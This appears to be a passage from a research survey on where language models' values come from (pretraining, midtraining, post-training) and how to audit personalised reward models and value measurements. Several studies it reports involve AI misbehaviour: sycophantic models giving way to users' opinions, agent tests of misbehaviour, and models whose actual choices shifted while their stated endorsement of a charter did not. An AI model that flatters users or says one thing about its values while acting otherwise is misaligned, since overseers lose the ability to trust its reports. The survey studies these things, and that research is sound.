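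*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) sets up a cleaner conflict in an invented world. Its models decide which crew gets each trading run, either by following a charter that never mentions cost or by choosing the cheapest crew. One model was trained on 190 million tokens of midtraining text, half of it about dispatchers who follow the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. In new cases where the two differed, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

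The researchers then replaced 164 of those examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew. Charter-following fell to 13%. A model midtrained on material about maximising profit instead was less fragile, with its profit-seeking falling from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the two charter models still described and endorsed the charter at about the same rate, so asking about their values would not have revealed the change.

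Other results depend on what the later training contains. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) followed up the work on AI discourse. According to Baines and colleagues, it found that the effects tend to disappear when developers train the model to reason. Anthropic's work on Model Spec midtraining (2026), which uses documents about a model's intended values, found a lasting benefit. Models trained on these documents before alignment training misbehaved less in tests of AI agents than models given only alignment training, whether that alignment training used 1,250 examples or 80,000.

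The tuned-policy formula helps explain this. If two answers have the same reward, the exponential factors cancel and the tuned model keeps the base model's odds between them. Values from pretraining therefore matter most where later training doesn't favor one answer over another. This is a problem for individual users, who can state only a few wishes. For everything they leave out, the base model acts as a prior, as white noise did for forward-backward models, but this prior is learned from what other people wrote.

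### How far post-training moves values

Post-training can substantially change the values it does address. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four base models on one of two public collections of example conversations. During training, they repeatedly asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing.

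A small Llama model trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, became 38 percentage points more likely to give neutral answers about immigration. Most of that change came in the first tenth of training. The same base model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, became only 1 point more likely to be neutral and 15 points more likely to be supportive. Each model shifted toward the most common stance in its dataset. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The datasets' creators had meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold views on immigration.

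Preference training on two standard datasets had less effect, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same position and differ in style. With one of the datasets, though, two of the three training methods made answers on climate change 20 and 27 points more supportive, so Bhatia and colleagues slightly understate the change when they call it minimal.

The training method mattered more when the pairs of answers were constructed to take opposite positions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs without a separate reward model, increased support for immigration by 53 points. A standard reinforcement-learning method with an explicit KL penalty left support unchanged. Weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts, as the tuned-policy formula predicts.

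Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned 11 copies of one Llama base model on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States answer differently. The training mixtures ranged from entirely Republican answers to entirely Democratic ones. Among the trained models' answers that matched either party, the Democratic share ranged from 0% to 99%. On questions covered in training, the models' answers were more lopsided than the mixture, though less so when the models were trained to reason before answering.

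A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture made every copy agree equally with the two parties again. DPO corrected the most one-sided copies only when a clear majority of the answers favoured the other side. When the last stages included group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several sampled answers, some copies stayed one-sided whatever the mixture.

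Further training can change a model's answers while leaving its earlier preference recoverable. Liu and colleagues took models that leaned Democratic at the end of training and partly undid the last training stage. Models that had originally leaned Republican switched 59% of their Democratic answers to the Republican position, compared with 1% for models that had leaned Democratic all along. Two models can therefore give the same answers but behave very differently after a small change to their weights.

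Preferences can also spread through data that contain no opinions. In one experiment, the politically trained models answered school mathematics problems, and smaller models trained on those answers picked up some of the political leaning. A developer who uses another company's model to write training examples may therefore pass that model's values on to their own.

Some habits seem to owe almost nothing to pretraining. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) followed 29 models from their base versions to release and recorded which questions each one gave way on when a user stated an opposing opinion. The base models' patterns had a median match of 0.03 with those of the released models, where 1 is a full match. Later training can also strengthen good habits. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026)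 trained a model on realistic scenarios that reward beneficial traits. Its behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the training domains, and the gains held up when people tried to undermine them.

These results are consistent with the finding that reward models inherit values. Christian and colleagues held the preference data fixed and changed the base model, so they could detect only what the base contributes. Bhatia and colleagues kept the base model fixed, changed the later data, and explicitly set pretraining aside. Liu and colleagues did the same and never scored the base models, so they found that the effects of earlier post-training persist. A study that varied both stages and measured the same values throughout could measure how much each contributes. Until then, the evidence does not show that a model's values come mostly from one stage.

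### What the remedies do

A language model has to give every possible answer some probability, so it always has a default. An equal split between A and B is still a default, and it suits some users better than others. A remedy can remove a particular preference or replace it with another, but it can't leave the model without a default.

Filtering the pretraining data comes closest to removing these values. Taking out discussion of AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 31%, and developers didn't have to specify what the model should value instead. But filtering works only for preferences that developers can link to recognisable documents. No blocklist could find the text that makes "Freedom" more likely than "Love", because that preference probably comes from millions of ordinary sentences. When Minder and colleagues filtered out harmful documents, the model still ranked learning and creativity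 as its most important values, as the unfiltered model did. Filtering also removes knowledge, which hurts users who want to discuss the missing subject.

Adding documents had a much larger effect, and it plainly replaces one set of values with another, since the score of 9% reflects what the developers wanted AI systems to do. Most users would welcome that for behaviour such as deception. On matters where people reasonably differ, however, it replaces the preferences of many anonymous writers with those of one company, although the company can at least publish what it added.

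The method is also less reliable than that figure suggests. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the hope is that learning from documents should force a model to extract general concepts, while question-and-answer pairs let it pick up narrow patterns. Baines and colleagues tested this with two charter rules that were absent from their fine-tuning examples. Training on documents about the charter raised compliance with those rules from 19% to 53% in their largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains were smaller when the documents described the rules without showing anyone following them.

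More preference data replaces the base model's leaning with the raters' average. The gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models nearly closed at around 100,000 preference pairs because both models moved towards the same data. The choice of base model then matters less, but a user who disagrees with the average rater is no better off, and an individual can't supply that much data. If the responses in each pair differ mainly in style, even a large number of pairs may not change the model's values.

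Balanced fine-tuning looks more like removal, because it brought the politically trained models back to equal agreement with both parties. But a model can score as balanced without being neutral on each question, by siding firmly with Democrats on half of them and with Republicans on the other half. The balance also depends on which two groups the developer chose to compare.

Switching to another base model also replaces one set of values with another, usually without anyone knowing everything that will change. Moving from Llama to Gemma replaces a leaning towards freedom with one towards love, and nobody has published a full list of the other changes. Switching could still help if users could choose the model. In the example with answers A and B, a service that kept both base models could give everyone their preferred answer 96% of the time. But people don't fall into just two groups. To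 match users on ten independent yes-or-no values, the service would need 1,024 base models, and people would no longer share one model of the world.

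## Testing whether the separation holds

Every language model has default behavior, and every control model reflects the recordings it was trained on. An evaluator can measure how much these still affect what each user gets by testing the system on objectives it can't fully represent, changing a user's reward in ways that should or shouldn't affect the outcome, and swapping the base model or dataset while keeping the user the same. The evaluator also needs to check the results for the worst-served users, because an average can hide them.

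### Objectives the developers did not plan for

The tester starts by asking people who have never seen the system's features to say what they want. For each resulting reward r, least squares finds the closest reward in the feature span, φ · z. If the features include a constant, the share of the reward that they miss is

average of (r − φ · z)² / variance of r

The tester picks objectives whose shares range from 0 to nearly 1. For each objective, the tester compares the system's return with that of a specialist, an ordinary agent trained on the same data for that one reward. The return matters more than the share because the missing part of a reward may not affect any decision.

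The comparison also helps locate a fault. If the specialist fails too, the data probably lack something the objective requires. If only the shared system fails, the tester can search for a better task vector through practice. If the search finds one, the system misread the objective. Otherwise, the features or the shared networks are more likely to be the cause.

With a language model, the tester can hold out a taste instead. For example, the developer could remove every comparison decided by humour from the training data, and the tester could recruit someone who cares mostly about humour.

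### Rescaling, shifting and reversing a reward

Next, the tester replaces r with νr + ξ, where ν is positive. With γ = 0.9, adding ξ to the reward at every step adds 10ξ to the value of every policy, so the best policy stays the same and the system's behaviour should not change. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* used this property to show that a forward-backward model had not converged exactly.

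There are two exceptions. If an episode ends on arrival, a robot that loses 1 point per step has a reason to hurry, but adding 2 to every step's reward means it gains 1 point for each step it stays away. In a system with a KL penalty, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight, so behaviour should change. Adding the same amount to every reward should still make no difference in such a system, because it multiplies the weight of every answer by the same number.

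Reversing the reward should change behaviour, as it did when Sobal and colleagues turned a target into a pursuer that the agent had to avoid. Suppose the office robot delivers 20 letters a day when it follows recorded habits, 30 for a user who values letters, and 18 for a user who wants none delivered, when a specialist could deliver none. A test with only the first user would look like a success, even though the robot barely responds to the second. The tester should list in advance any reversals that fixed safety rules are meant to block, so that a refusal to deceive someone, for example, doesn't count as a failure.

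### A two-by-two audit

To measure the influence of the base model, the tester builds the same assistant on each of two base models and tests both versions with the same users. In this invented example, user A values independence and user B values family ties. The table shows the share of career-advice answers that put independence first.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| First base model | 0.80 | 0.50 |
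| Second base model | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The gap between the users is 0.30 on the first base model and 0.50 on the second, so the average user effect is 0.40. Changing the base model moves the share by 0.20 for A and 0.40 for B, so the average base-model effect is 0.30. Under full separation, the base-model effect would be zero for each user. An average of zero would not be enough, because a rise of 0.30 for one user and a fall of 0.30 for the other would also average to zero. The user effect matters as well, since a system that ignored everyone's wishes could also have a base-model effect of zero.

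The base-model effect is 0.20 larger for B than for A, a difference called an interaction. Under the tuned-policy formula, the odds of an answer are the base model's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the user's reward. If the rewards stay fixed, a new base model should therefore divide both users' odds by the same number. Here A's odds fall from 4 to 1.5, a factor of 2.7, while B's fall from 1 to 1/9, a factor of 9. So the base model probably affects more than the starting probabilities. For example, the developer may have built the reward model from the same base.

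These shares are estimates, and with n independent answers in a cell, the standard error of a share p is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 answers per cell, the 95% interval is about 0.22 to 0.38 for the base-model effect and 0.03 to 0.37 for the interaction. With 25 per cell, the base-model effect is still clearly above zero, but the interaction could be due to chance. The answers should come from many prompts, the same ones in every cell, because a hundred answers to one prompt measure behavior only on that prompt. The intervals apply only to these two users and two base models.

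The audit works for robots if the tester trains the system on two datasets. The tester can train a specialist on each dataset to see how much of the difference comes from missing experience.

A test should also check which part of the system produces a user effect. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested reward models that picked the best of 64 drafts for each user. Giving the reward model another user's fitted parameters changed the score, a measure of overlap with a reference text, by at most 0.0008. The language model had seen the user's profile when writing the drafts, so they were already personalised and the personal part of the reward model added almost nothing.

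### The worst-served users

If a system satisfies nine users 90% of the time and a tenth user 10% of the time, its average is 82%. A system that satisfies all ten 80% of the time has a lower average, but many people would prefer it.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) compared eight ways of learning personal preferences. One of its datasets has eight simulated users, one of whom agrees with the majority's choice only 33% of the time. A single shared reward failed this user, while training a separate reward model for each user preserved the minority view. The method with the best average accuracy helped only partly, so a developer who chose by average accuracy would have picked the wrong method for this person.

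Averages can also hide harm to a group. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues simulated letting different samples of Americans choose one language model for everyone. When 100 white participants chose, average ratings across the population tended to be higher than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off. When people saw the most popular model alongside three others, even that model was their first choice only 45% of the time.

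Reporting the lowest score can mislead too, because a user can score low by chance. Eldagla and colleagues' test on PRISM had 1,029 users with a median of 15 held-out comparisons each. If a model predicted every user's choices with 60% accuracy and each user had 15 comparisons, the lowest-scoring user would typically score about 20%. A tester can avoid this problem by using half of each person's answers to find the worst-served tenth of users and the other half to score them, or by naming the groups of interest in advance.

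Personalisation can also make a model worse at things everyone needs. Dong and colleagues found that scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20% after they fitted reward models to individuals.

### What benchmark scores measure

Many control benchmarks compare a shared model's return with a specialist's. Suppose the shared model scores 600, the specialist 800 and the recorded behaviour 500. The shared model reaches 75% of the specialist's score but closes only a third of the gap between the recorded behaviour and the specialist. Neither figure is much evidence of how the shared model would perform on objectives unlike those in the benchmark. A success rate leaves out even more, because a robot that reaches the post room counts as successful even if it went through the nursery.

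For language models, the usual measure is how often a reward model correctly predicts a person's choices. Measuring this accuracy on new users, rather than on new answers from familiar users, tests whether the system can adapt to a stranger. In both cases, accuracy doesn't measure the quality of the responses that a language model gives after being optimized against the reward model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy.

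People's inconsistency also limits accuracy. If someone who sees the same pair twice makes the same choice 80% of the time, and their slips are independent, then each choice departs from their usual preference about 11% of the time, so even a perfect model of their taste would predict only about 89% of their choices. Dong and colleagues call the gap between this ceiling and the accuracy of a single shared reward the "room for personalization". The importance of a gain depends on the size of this gap, since two points would close most of a three-point gap but little of a thirty-point one.

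A model may also score well without using the information the test is about. *CommunityBench* (2026), which tests whether models can identify a community from its preferences, removes the preference data and measures accuracy again. If accuracy barely falls, the model may be relying on leaked answers or surface cues.

### Why published results disagree

The one-step FB paper notes that earlier papers reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks, so it reimplements every method from scratch. This allows a comparison under the same conditions, but a competing method may do worse than it would in its original code.

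Small implementation details can affect results more than the idea being tested. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's code, besides its formatting bug, loaded part of an unrelated internal layer instead of the pretrained reward model's scoring layer. This anchored LoRe's features to the wrong direction and made the baseline wrong too. When they tuned their own method, different random starting weights moved accuracy by about 3 points, while most settings they compared differed by about 0.1, so they would have been choosing settings by luck without the same starting weights in every run.

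The split between training and test data also matters. If the same response appears in both training and test pairs, a model can memorise that the response usually wins. Eldagla and colleagues therefore put all the pairs from one conversation turn in the same set.

Datasets also differ in how much people disagree. Kang contrasts papers that report gains from personalisation with work by Rezk and colleagues (2025), who found that non-personalised methods often did as well or better. Both findings can be correct. Dong and colleagues found that methods differed by up to 36% when users strongly disagreed, but most methods performed about equally on human judgements of summaries, where people disagreed less.

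### Why synthetic users flatter a method

Simulated users are perfectly consistent, so a model can in principle predict their choices with 100% accuracy. Their creators can also decide how much they disagree with one another. In one synthetic dataset that Dong and colleagues used, at least 30% of users opposed the majority on 98% of the pairs, compared with 27% of the pairs in the human summary judgements.

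Simulated users may follow the same formula that the method assumes. PersonalLLM, for example, creates new users by mixing the scores of eight reward models, so a system with eight shared features could in principle represent every one of these users exactly. Nobody knows whether eight features would be enough for real people. In *P-GenRM* (2026), a baseline that could read a person's past choices predicted their new choices with only 56% to 59% accuracy on two datasets of real users.

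Dong and colleagues defend synthetic data as a controlled way to see how a dataset's properties affect a method. It is also useful for checking whether a method can find individual differences. If a method can't find differences that researchers planted in the data, its failure to find any in real people is little evidence that they don't exist.

### How stable are measured values?

The results of auditing a language model depend on how the tester asks the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the answer scale, or asking for the full answer instead of its number, often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. In a second test, models compared cover letters written to express different cultural values.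 Asking for an explanation before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. The original experiment forced the model to choose. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but when they added a neutral option, the model chose it in every comparison.

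Mazeika and colleagues can reasonably reply by pointing to their robustness checks. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the preferences stayed coherent when Mazeika's team translated the questions into seven languages, rephrased them or changed the option labels. The neutral answer may also show only how a model responds when someone asks directly about the value of lives. An assistant that has to rank grant applications can't answer "no preference", so a forced choice may better predict what it does in that task. Khan and colleagues themselves say that stable preferences may exist in specific circumstances.

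Trhlik and colleagues tested whether models' preferences stay stable when the task changes. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, which answered either a bare question or the same question while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. Changing the task affected the choices far more than paraphrasing did. The ranking of outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. A model that treated one outcome as worth two of another in one task might treat it as worth about five in a different task. The bare question also wasn't a neutral average, since all five models favoured richer countries more when answering it than they did on average across tasks.

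Other results suggest that some measurements are much steadier than others. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording a values questionnaire changed scores by 9.3% on average, compared with 2.5% for decisions about concrete scenarios. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) found that paraphrasing usually left results unchanged, but reordering multiple-choice options substantially changed the choices of all six models.

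Option order also casts doubt on part of the evidence about political fine-tuning. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the measured effect of the training mixture usually changed direction. Their main result held under several other prompt formats, but the models may have learned the positions of answers as well as the opinions in them.

A careful audit would use tasks from real users, randomise the order of any options and repeat the two-by-two table with several wordings. If the base-model effect is 0.30 with one wording and −0.10 with another, the first figure doesn't describe a general leaning. Differences between tasks take more judgement to interpret, because a user may want a different approach in a school essay than in a Reddit post.

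### Datasets of real people's preferences

PRISM and Community Alignment are the two main public datasets that link many choices to individual people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares them.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
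| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| People who judged each prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The figure of 15,000 participants often attached to Community Alignment refers to a separate survey by the same researchers.

PRISM's participants said which qualities mattered to them, then talked with 21 language models about subjects they chose, often controversial ones, and rated the responses. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities people had named and the reasons they later gave for choosing responses, so a system could serve the same person differently depending on which of the two it used.

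Zhang and colleagues identify a problem with how such datasets get their responses. They asked 21 models everyday questions and found that in 60% to 80% of cases, four responses from the same model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that put security first. People who wanted such a response couldn't choose it. For Community Alignment, the researchers therefore asked a model to write several responses at once that represent diverse values. In tests with PRISM's prompts and an AI judge in place of people, fine-tuning on ordinary responses barely taught models a chosen set of values. Models fine-tuned on the more varied responses beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time.

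Similar responses could explain why Eldagla and colleagues found no individual preferences in PRISM, but they found none in Community Alignment either. Their Community Alignment test used 200 people and only English comparisons, which excluded most of the dataset's languages. It had a median of 225 pairs per person, so a shortage of answers is unlikely to explain the result.

Neither dataset follows people as they use an assistant over time. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) calls for a large collection of realistic preferences from returning users. Researchers gathering it could show some users the same pair of responses months apart to measure how consistent their preferences are. They could also let each user judge the responses written for that user, which *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* considers the ideal test.
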